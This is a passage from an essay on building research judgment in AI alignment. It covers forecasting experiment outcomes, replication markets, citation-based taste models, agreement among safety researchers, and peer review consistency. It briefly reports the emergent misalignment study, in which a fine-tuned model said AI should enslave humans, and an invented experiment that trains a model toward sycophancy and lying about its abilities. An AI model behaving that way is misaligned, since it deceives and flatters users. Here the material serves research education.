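Averaging probably helped here because the experts were estimating quantities, so guesses that were too high partly offset guesses that were too low. The three known results also gave everyone the same scale to work from. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' test had no such reference points and had to choose between two methods, at least one of which was new.

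DellaVigna and Pope also found that experts did better than non-experts at forecasting the amount of effort, but no better at ranking the conditions by effectiveness. This is discouraging for research judgment, because choosing the next experiment is mostly ranking. A learner who wants to choose better should therefore score the order of their forecasts as well as the size of their errors. The ranking result also suggests that a mentor's seniority is poor evidence that they can predict results. It's better to score some of the mentor's forecasts.

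### Will the finding hold up?

Researchers also have to decide which published results to build on. Psychologists and economists have tested this skill by asking colleagues to predict which findings will replicate, that is, appear again when a new team repeats the study on new participants.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets for studies from leading psychology journals. Researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implied a 70% chance. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the study would replicate, the markets were right about 71% of the 41 studies with known outcomes. A survey of the traders before the markets opened was right about 58%.

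Prediction markets had mixed accuracy in later replication projects. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments. Market prices implied that about 75% would replicate, but only 11 (61%) did. Two years later, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) replicated. The market correctly predicted the outcomes of 18 of the 21, and its average price of 63% nearly matched the actual replication rate.

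*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. Markets were right 73% of the time, with a range of roughly 64% to 81% from sampling error alone. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the findings replicated. Market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58 and average survey answers at 0.56, so a research group that wants to test itself this way can do nearly as well by averaging private probabilities as by setting up a market.

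This task may be easier than predicting a new experiment, because the forecasters can see the original result and its statistics. Gordon and colleagues found that the p-value in an original study was related to whether the study replicated. A surprising effect that barely reached statistical significance in 40 people is unlikely to replicate, and researchers can learn to notice such warning signs. The same habit is useful in alignment, for example when judging whether a result from one small language model is likely to appear in another.

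These scores are mostly for groups, so they don't show how well a typical researcher does alone. Replication also doesn't show whether a finding is important, because a trivial finding may replicate every time and a failed replication may lead to a much better question.

### Which papers will matter later?

Predicting results or replications doesn't test whether someone can pick work that other people will use. The usual measure of this is citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the potential impact of a paper p as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive:

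I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. By this definition, good judgment is the ability to tell which of two papers has the higher I(p).

Nobody can observe that sum, so Tong and colleagues used actual citation counts. They paired papers from the same field and about the same date, because older papers and papers in crowded fields collect more citations. One paper in each pair had significantly more citations than the other. They made about 720,000 training pairs from 2.1 million papers and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in a pair had more citations.

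Tong and colleagues' best model was right 82.7% of the time on held-out pairs and 83.1% on papers from 2025, published after its training data ends. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%. The training still helped when they matched pairs by author and institution or by topic, so the models weren't just recognising famous names or fashionable subjects.

The trained model also picked the paper with the better review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference, 88.5% of the time, and the one that got more attention online 86.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned something general about scientific value, though it may equally have learned what kinds of papers catch people's interest. They accept that citations are an imperfect signal and that some important papers get few at first.

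*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* raises a stronger objection, that citations reflect visibility, prestige and social networks more than research quality. Citations also take years to accumulate, which doesn't matter for exercises on old papers but makes them useless as feedback on a decision made this month.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure whether a language model can anticipate what a research community will do next. They had language model agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature of four areas of machine learning up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. For each 2026 paper, a language model checked whether any of the most similar proposals had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

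Zhong and colleagues give rarer matches more weight. If a fraction p of the human-written papers match another human-written paper on some part, such as the problem or the approach, that part gets a weight of −log₂ p. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper, but only 4% shared an approach. A matching problem therefore gets a weight of about 1.8, and a matching approach gets about 4.6, roughly two and a half times as much.

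By this measure, the agents' proposals reached only 18% of the level at which the 2026 papers matched one another. Agents often found the same problems and motivations as people but rarely the same approaches. Writing more proposals helped only a little.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal without a match might be a good direction nobody has taken yet. To check, they asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 papers and proposals without telling them which were which. Reviewers rated the chance of success at 47 out of 100 for unmatched proposals, 54 for matched ones and about 70 for human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that poor matching reflects a deficit in taste.

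Their comparison of models casts doubt on this. Of the six models they tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas and got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Predicting what researchers will do and proposing good research seem to be partly separate skills.

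In alignment, a researcher could predict which topics will become popular without predicting how well the methods will work. Someone who expected many papers on sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have been right about the field's direction, but that wouldn't have helped them foresee that simple baselines would match the method on several tasks. In a young field, a large share of researchers can pursue the same disappointing idea at once.

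### Do experienced safety researchers agree?

Baig and colleagues tested whether AI safety researchers agree in their judgments of research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

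Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. With two proposals to choose between, random choices would agree half the time.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

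Across all judgments, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't help. Two people who discuss a proposal may settle on a view that others don't share. Only strongly confident judgments made after discussion showed clear agreement with outsiders.

Even that 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the plausible range is about 55% to 79%. The true uncertainty is greater because the same researchers and proposals appear repeatedly. Baig and colleagues credit the discussion with part of the improvement, since averaging the two partners' scores from before they talked gave only 57% agreement. But strong judgments had already reached 59% before discussion, and the nine-point rise to 68% could easily be chance in a sample this small.

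Researchers can have some judgment even if they seldom agree with each other. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each pick it 62% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They will agree on 53% of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²). If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68%. Agreement can therefore understate accuracy, but it can also overstate it, because researchers who learned from the same mentors and read the same papers will share some of their errors.

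The recorded discussions give some idea of why people disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise (23%)
- different weights on importance, tractability and novelty (21%)
- one researcher misreading the proposal (17%)
- one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work (9%)
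- confusing text (6%)
- uncertainty about how closely a proposal should answer the question (5%)
- other reasons (19%)

Nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more careful reading or a literature search could fix. Differences in factual expectations are harder to settle, though an experiment may sometimes settle them. People who value novelty differently can also disagree without either necessarily being mistaken.

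### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues wanted a benchmark with clearer answers, so they kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs.

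One study estimated human accuracy by comparing each researcher's choice with scores from people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Excluding ties, the outside scores favoured the researcher's choice in 77% of 85 pairs of proposals.

The filter used only one researcher's confidence and scores, so it didn't just select the cases where everyone agreed. But Baig and colleagues had tested how such filters affected agreement in the same data, so the result may be a little optimistic. It also depends on a few proposals, and without the four that appear most often, human agreement is about 70%. Agreement ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which surplus pairs are randomly dropped. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs.

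The 77% figure is how often safety researchers agree when one of them sees a large and obvious difference. Agreement across all judgments was close to 50%, so a learner should expect less agreement on ordinary choices between reasonable proposals.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 language models on the benchmark. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59% and three versions of GPT-5.6 at 48%. The best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. By contrast, GPT-5.4 could pick the more cited of two papers about 82% of the time. The pairs may differ in difficulty, but predicting a paper's popularity also seems quite different from predicting safety researchers' opinions of it.

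Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare human-written proposals with model-written ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, and ratings that unreliable could have hidden a considerable difference in quality. Anyone comparing their own ideas from before and after practice will have the same problem unless they first check that their judges agree with one another.

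Another possible standard is what the people running a project decided to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* reports a small trial in which ten people read the goal and results of a published project and chose between two next steps. One came from the project's researchers and the other from a similar paper. Participants picked the researchers' step in 61.1% of 95 choices.

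The score is less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Always choosing the step closer to the project description in wording and content would have scored 80% without any judgment about research, because that was the authors' step in 64 of the 80 pairs in the full set. The study also doesn't treat the authors' choices as correct answers, and a participant may have had good reasons to prefer the other step.

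### What happens when two committees review the same papers?

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice run a much larger test of agreement by having two separate peer-review committees judge the same submissions. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 26% of 166 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 submissions in 2021.

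The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but committees will often agree on a rejection by chance because most submissions get rejected. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, so the real committees did better than chance, though not by a huge margin.

The disagreement also affects a large share of accepted papers. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 23. Each committee would then reject about 11 or 12 of the 25 papers the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence about a researcher's judgment.

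Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, followed up on its papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Review scores correlated with citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

This needn't conflict with the success of Tong and colleagues' model in predicting ICLR review scores, because they tested it on submissions in general, and it's easier to tell a strong submission from a weak one than to rank papers that have already passed review. The same may be true when mentors judge proposals. If several experienced people think a proposal is bad, a learner should take that seriously, but a preference for one good proposal over another may depend largely on who read them.

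### Interpreting one's own scores

A learner who predicts the winner in 60 of 100 comparisons can be fairly confident, but only just, that they are beating chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 69%) and so know something about which methods work in that area. A low score could mean that the methods performed about equally well, rather than that the learner has poor judgment. Mule and colleagues sorted most of their pairs by the size of the performance gap, and a learner could do the same and start with the widest gaps. Someone who can't predict even those probably lacks basic knowledge of the methods.

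Poor scores on predicting replications may be easier to improve, because the learner can see which signs they ignored. If they expected nearly everything to replicate, they should start from a lower base rate. If they were wrong mainly about small studies with marginal results, they know what to check next time. A good score is a reason to trust their reading of evidence, but it doesn't show that they can think of a question worth studying.

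A learner who scores badly against citation counts, because they keep preferring papers that few people cite, may have poor judgment or may care about something the field neglects. A high score shows that they understand what attracts other researchers. This is useful for deciding how to present work or judging whether anyone else is likely to take up a problem, but a high score is a poor reason to choose one alignment agenda over another.

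Disagreement between a learner and a mentor is most useful when they find its cause. If the learner misread the proposal, they can read more carefully next time. If they expected a technique to generalise and the mentor didn't, they may be able to test it with an experiment. Perfect agreement is a poor goal, because a learner who always agreed would be copying the mentor's mistakes. If a mentor is right 80% of the time, a learner with perfect judgment would agree with them only 80% of the time.

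With any measure, it helps to compare the learner's score with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Such a rule might be to choose the simpler method, predict that every study with a p-value just below 0.05 will fail to replicate, or pick the paper on the more popular topic. If the rule does as well as the learner, the learner can use it for similar decisions and practice on the cases it gets wrong.

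## Does predicting results before running experiments train judgment?

Forecasting is the easiest of these exercises to start, because anyone who already runs experiments needs only a minute or two to write down the result they expect. People become better calibrated when they forecast and see their scores. There is less evidence that they get better at telling which events will happen, and hardly any on whether forecasting helps researchers choose better experiments.

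### How to forecast an experiment

1. State an event that someone else could check, including the measurement and the threshold. "The classifier will work" is too vague, but "the classifier will get at least 80% of 200 new replies right" is fine.
2. Give a probability, the main reason for it and one reason it might be wrong.
3. Write down what you will do next if the event happens, and what you will do if it doesn't.
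4. Run the experiment without changing the event or the threshold. If a bug spoils the run, cancel the forecast whichever way the result was going.
5. Record the outcome and the squared error.
6. If the forecast was badly off, write down why.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) took particular care over the first step in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each of their questions is whether fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small dataset) will increase a particular bad behavior, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For a "yes", the increase must be statistically significant and also larger than the drift that appears when the same model trains on harmless data. The second condition is there because, with 200 test questions, even a trivial change can be significant. A researcher working alone can do something similar by deciding how large a change would have to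 be to matter to them.

The third step can be useful before the experiment runs. If a researcher would do the same thing next whatever the result, the experiment probably isn't worth running. This is the only step that directly concerns which experiments to run, and people in a hurry are likely to skip it.

In the last step, the researcher should work out whether a wrong prediction came from a mistake in the code, a measurement that didn't capture what they meant, ignorance of a fact they could have looked up, or a wrong belief about how the model works. Sometimes there was no mistake, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen about three times in ten. Someone who invents a lesson for each of these misses will learn many false lessons.

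### Ten forecasts from an invented project

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small language model on 1,000 conversations in which an assistant praises bad business plans. They want to know whether the model will start flattering people about other subjects, and whether a linear probe can detect the flattery from the model's internal activity. They make ten forecasts.

| | Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
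|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model praises at least 80 of 100 new bad business plans | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | It endorses false medical claims at least 20 points more often than before | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | It lies about its own abilities at least 10 points more often than before | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| 4 | With half the training data, it still praises at least 60 of the 100 plans | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
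| 5 | A probe detects flattery about business plans with at least 90% accuracy | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 6 | The same probe reaches 80% on medical conversations | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 7 | Removing the direction the probe found halves the flattery | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 8 | Removing it costs less than 2 points on a general knowledge test | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 9 | Adding 10% honest conversations to the training data halves the flattery | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
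| 10 | A second model also shows the increase in forecast 2 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |

The squared errors add up to 2.53, so the Brier score is 0.253. Suppose that 12 of the 20 events the researcher forecast in their previous project came true. Answering with that 60% base rate every time would have scored 0.26. The skill score is 1 − 0.253/0.26, or about 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than the base rate. The researcher's ten separate judgments were therefore only slightly more accurate than answering 60% every time.

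To check calibration, the researcher can group forecasts with similar probabilities. Seven of the ten forecasts were at 70% or more, averaging 80%, and four of those seven events happened. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or fewer happen about 15% of the time. The forecasts also overlap (2 and 10 concern the same effect), so they provide less information than ten independent ones would.

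The pattern of errors is more useful. Forecasts 2, 3, 6 and 10 were all about whether something would carry over to a new subject, behaviour or model. The researcher gave them an average probability of 75%, but only one came true, and the four account for two-thirds of the total error. For forecast 6, the researcher had written that the probe was probably detecting a general tendency to please. When they examined the probe's mistakes, they found it had mostly picked up on the vocabulary of business plans. Giving all four forecasts 50% would have lowered the Brier score to 0.185. But the researcher arrived at the rule of giving such forecasts 50% after seeing the results, so they need to test it on the next project before trusting it.

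### Why write it down?

Without a written forecast, people tend to misremember what they expected, an error called hindsight bias. In the early 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes how he asked them, between two weeks and six months after the visits, what they had originally predicted. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. They were convinced their memories were accurate.

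In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff then looked for the same bias in judgments about research. They discuss a complaint many scientists have heard, that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it. They gave participants descriptions of experiments with two possible results. Some participants learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely later trials were to give the same result. Others made this estimate for each possible result without knowing which had occurred. Participants who knew the result thought it more likely to repeat, so they saw it as more inevitable. The gap shrank when participants had to explain how the opposite result might have happened.

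Hindsight bias hinders learning because researchers often notice that a belief needs to change when a result surprises them. Someone who feels they half expected every result will see nothing to correct. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it, so researchers can't rely on knowing about it. A dated forecast records that a researcher gave a result, say, a 20% chance before the experiment, even if the result feels obvious afterward.

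Results also affect how people judge an experiment's design. Bradon found in *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs* that knowing the outcome influenced people's ratings of a design more than any other factor. A researcher who wants to know whether they design experiments well should therefore rate each design when they write the forecast, and not change the rating after seeing the result.

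### Does training make people better forecasters?

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people completed 11 sessions in which they gave probabilities for their answers to 200 general knowledge questions and then received detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Only 24 people took part in the two experiments, so the extent of the transfer is uncertain.

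The speed of the improvement suggests that people simply adjusted the size of the probabilities they reported, for instance by saying 80% when they would previously have said 90%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought this likely. The adjustment is worth learning and may take only a couple of hundred questions. But lowering every forecast by ten points leaves their order unchanged, so it won't help anyone decide which of two experiments is more likely to work. Koriat and colleagues also found that people became better calibrated when they had to write down a reason their answer might be wrong, which is why the second step of the procedure asks for one.

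Larger experiments took place in the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that training in probability improved both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Putting forecasters in teams also helped, as did grouping the best ones together.

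Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would have averaged between 0.178 and 0.188. This is a small gain, but the training took less than an hour, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception to the generally poor record of attempts to train people out of their biases.

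However, the project randomised instruction, not practice. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, look for other points of view and review their forecasts afterwards. Chang and colleagues say that future work should find out which parts helped. Forecasters who practised more were also more accurate, but they chose how much to forecast, and people tend to do more of what they are good at. The same problem affects *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which found that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that required deliberate practice. These forecasters also had more political knowledge, did better at inductive reasoning and had more chances to work in strong teams.

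*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* tested training that is a little closer to what a researcher would do alone. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The analysis was exploratory and compared students matched on other characteristics, so it is weaker evidence than the tournaments.

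### How similar is research to geopolitics?

Predicting whether a government will fall by June is in some respects like predicting an experiment's result. The exact event has never happened before, but forecasters and researchers can both use similar cases to estimate a base rate, and they learn the answer within weeks or months. The habit of starting from a base rate ought to be useful in either job.

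In a tournament, the organisers write the questions, but researchers write their own and can make them easy without noticing. Researchers can also influence the outcome, unlike volunteers forecasting an election. A researcher who has predicted that a method will work may spend an extra week getting it to work, which improves their score without improving their judgment. Political forecasters also gain a lot by updating as news arrives, whereas someone running an overnight experiment makes one forecast and sees the result in the morning. The 6 to 11% is therefore only a rough guide to what a researcher could gain.

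Chen and colleagues' benchmark shows how much knowing a base rate can help forecasts in alignment. It has over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 language models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. Anyone who knew this rate and always answered 22% would have had a Brier score of about 0.17.

Their best forecaster combined four numbers in a simple statistical formula. Two were a language model's ratings of how strongly and how broadly a dataset encouraged misbehaviour. The others were the base rate for that kind of misbehaviour and how often the model already showed it. The formula scored 0.134. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers and asked for its own forecast, it scored 0.206, worse than the constant 22%. It ranked the cases by risk nearly as well as the formula did, so its error was mostly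 in the size of the probabilities. Given one case where misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, it would give the first a higher probability about 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the formula.

Chen and colleagues didn't test people, and they measured misbehaviour by a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how it behaves in conversation. But their questions have known answers, so a learner could forecast a hundred of them in a few afternoons. The same practice would take most of a year if the learner had to run their own experiments.

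### Forecasts about a mouse in a maze

Alignment researchers have occasionally collected forecasts before publishing a result. In 2023, Alex Turner led a team studying a small neural network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, so it wasn't clear where the mouse would go if the cheese was elsewhere. Each team member recorded predictions throughout the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Before releasing the results, Turner published the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invited readers to answer them.

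Many of the questions had thresholds. One was whether a linear probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. Another was whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of random mazes, by editing a small share of the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Readers gave probabilities for shares from 0.01% to 10%, and for the possibility that it couldn't be done at all. Four of them gave that possibility 7%, 15%, 20% and 75%.

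*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the team could draw the mouse to a nearby location by changing a single activation out of tens of thousands (0.01% of the total or less). This worked reliably when the location was in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. Readers who thought steering was impossible therefore seem to have been wrong, but the reader who said 75% could argue that the result doesn't cover "a range" of places "easily".

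Some questions were even harder to score because they asked what the team would conclude, which depends on the team as much as on the network. One reader declined to give a probability for these and wrote "conclude what you want". The analysis of the mouse's behaviour also changed. The team first picked out four features of a maze that seemed to predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese. In a follow-up with Turner, Peli found strong evidence for two of them and weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was a statistical artefact. Anyone who scored their forecast against the first analysis might therefore have learned the wrong lesson.

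One reader suggested writing predictions in the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it doesn't, I expect that". Someone who knows only that a prediction failed can usually find an excuse to keep their favourite assumption. In the invented log, the researcher could have written that the probe would score at least 80% on medical conversations if it was detecting a general tendency to please, and about 60% otherwise. A result of 62% would then count clearly against the assumption.

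### Who expected emergent misalignment?

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI systems should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

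Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the result. The researchers rated how surprising each item would be in a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. Mixing in the real result was a good precaution, because asking people about a strange outcome on its own suggests that it happened. The researchers didn't expect the result. Based on this survey, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up project, described it as highly unexpected.

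People who read about the result afterwards often found it less surprising. *On emergent misalignment* collects responses from people who called it straightforward, and Owain Evans, the team's senior member, replied to one of them by citing the survey. A reader who commented on the paper admitted that it had surprised them but wrote that "with hindsight it seems obvious".

The survey is fairly weak evidence about how well researchers forecast. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Ratings of surprise aren't probabilities, so nobody can use them to compute a Brier score or tell which researchers did best. Some people had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, and they can fairly claim this result as an instance. But that expectation would have fitted many other results equally well,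 so it implied only a small probability for this one.

### Cheaper outcomes

A researcher who runs only one or two experiments a week can forecast other people's. The simplest way is to read a paper's introduction and method, stop before the results, and write down some predictions. The emergent misalignment paper is good practice for anyone who hasn't read it closely, because it includes several variations on the main experiment. A learner could predict how often the model will misbehave in each of these cases:

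- it trains on the same requests, but the code is secure
- the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class
- it trains only on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666
- it sees 256 examples of insecure code in its prompt, without any training

Betley and colleagues found no misalignment in the first two cases, some in the third and none in the fourth. Anyone who thinks the main result was obvious should have been able to predict most of these results correctly.

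Turner promised to publish his team's results however they turned out, but most published papers report successes. A learner who always predicts that the new method will beat the old one will be right nearly every time and learn little. It's better to predict how large the improvement will be, which control experiment will weaken the paper's explanation, or which of several datasets will give the worst result. Learners can also predict which of two competing methods will do better, as in the pairs Wen and colleagues used to test experts.

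In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests another source of feedback. Researchers who brainstorm regularly have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and sooner or later other people will try some of the rest. Seeing someone else publish an idea can be uncomfortable, but it gives the researcher feedback without having to run the experiment. To use that feedback, they need to have written down what they expected the idea to achieve when they had it. Failures are again hard to see, because an idea that three other groups tried and abandoned will look like one that nobody tried. Asking colleagues which ideas they have given up on would uncover some of these failures.

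Predicting the results of published papers takes little effort, but it gives less practice at the whole task. A published paper already has a question and a measurement, and it usually leaves out the experiments that made no sense. Predicting a mentor's advice before hearing it also takes little effort.

### How long until improvement shows?

Suppose a researcher makes simple yes-or-no predictions and really is right 65% of the time. To show that they are doing better than chance, they need enough predictions for a statistical test. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number is

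n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the accuracy of guessing (0.5) and p₁ is the researcher's true accuracy (0.65). This gives about 85 predictions. At three a week, that would take a little over six months.

Showing improvement takes far longer. If a researcher's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, which would be an excellent result, they need about 350 predictions before the change and another 350 after it to detect the difference, because both accuracy estimates are uncertain. At three predictions a week, this would take more than four years. By then, the researcher would probably be working on different problems, so the two sets of predictions wouldn't be comparable.

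Severe overconfidence shows up much sooner. If someone gives each of twenty experiments a 90% chance of success, about eighteen should succeed. If only twelve do, the person is very unlikely to be well calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 2,500 attempts. A learner can therefore expect to correct their calibration within a few months, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants did after one round of feedback, but should not expect to prove from their log that they have become better at predicting which experiments will succeed.

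Researchers can get useful feedback sooner if several of them forecast the same experiments. When two researchers answer the same questions, differences in difficulty affect both equally, so it takes fewer forecasts to show who is better. If everyone on a team of five forecasts every member's experiments, each person also sees five times as many outcomes as they would alone. Even one forecast can be useful if it exposes a false belief, whatever its effect on the forecaster's average score.

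### Does forecasting encourage dull experiments?

A researcher can easily get a good score by running experiments whose results they already know. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, but only 0.05 on one with a 95% chance. Yet the less predictable experiment is likely to teach them much more. In information theory, the outcome of a 50% event provides one bit of information, and the outcome of a 95% event provides about 0.29 bits on average.

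The incentive to choose safe experiments is a serious problem if anyone uses the scores to reward or rank researchers. It's less serious for someone practising alone, but a learner who checks their average every week may still drift towards safe experiments. The skill score removes most of this incentive. If every experiment in a series has a 95% chance of success and the researcher predicts 95% each time, they do no better than the base rate, so their skill score is zero. It also helps to choose the experiment before thinking about how likely it is to succeed.

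Researchers can pursue long shots and still get a good Brier score if they estimate the odds accurately. If a researcher gives an experiment a 10% chance of success and is right about the odds, their expected score is 0.09, which is very good. The experiment may also be well worth running. If it takes two days and success would save fifty days of work, the expected saving is five days. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Christian Szegedy says that most of the cool things he did were ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. A researcher with a similar idea can predict a 10% chance of success and still try it.

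Uncertainty alone doesn't make an experiment worth running either. Nobody knows in advance whether a model's millionth training example contains an even number of words, but finding out would be useless. An experiment's value depends on whether the result would change what the researcher does, which they have already written down in the third step. When reviewing a log, it therefore makes sense to check how often results changed a decision as well as the Brier score. If nearly every forecast came true and the plan never changed, the researcher should probably run riskier experiments.

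Forecasting may also help researchers make use of surprises. Baker (1994) points out in *How Scientists Reason* that many psychology experiments have found that people doing science-like tasks ignore findings that don't fit their hypotheses. A number far from the forecast is harder to ignore. In the invented project, the probe's failure on medical conversations gave the researcher a squared error of 0.64, tied for the worst in the log, but the researcher also learned from it what the probe had really learned.

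## Do many short projects teach more than a few long ones?

Besides forecasting the results of experiments they already plan to run, researchers can get more feedback by finishing projects sooner. A researcher chooses what to work on about 25 times a year with two-week projects, but only twice with six-month projects. Several experienced alignment researchers tell beginners to start small, mainly because short projects teach people to run and interpret experiments. There is much less reason to think that short projects teach people to choose important problems, and their advocates mostly don't claim that they do.

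### Fast skills first

Nanda advises people entering interpretability to group research skills by how quickly feedback arrives, and to learn those with the quickest feedback first. The table summarizes his grouping. The last column is a rough guess at how often a five-day project would exercise each group.

| Feedback arrives in | Skills | Tries in five days |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result | Dozens |
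| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results | A few |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to drop a direction, spotting bad ideas without trying them | One or two |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | None |

Nanda suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Beginners then move to sprints of one or two weeks, and eventually a sprint that goes well becomes a longer project. They don't need to choose good problems at first. Nanda tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, and to more or less ignore research taste until they have the skills that develop faster.

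This order makes sense because a beginner whose experiment fails often can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug, so they learn little about choosing ideas. Once they can rule out bugs, a failed experiment gives them evidence about the idea.

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also stresses speed in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). He tells people to start with the easiest test of an idea, which is sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot. If the results look promising, they can add worked examples to the prompt, then generate many answers and keep the best, then fine-tune a model. Reinforcement learning comes last because it takes the most time and code. He wants experiments that researchers run often to take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening, look at the result in the morning and have the next ready by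 night.

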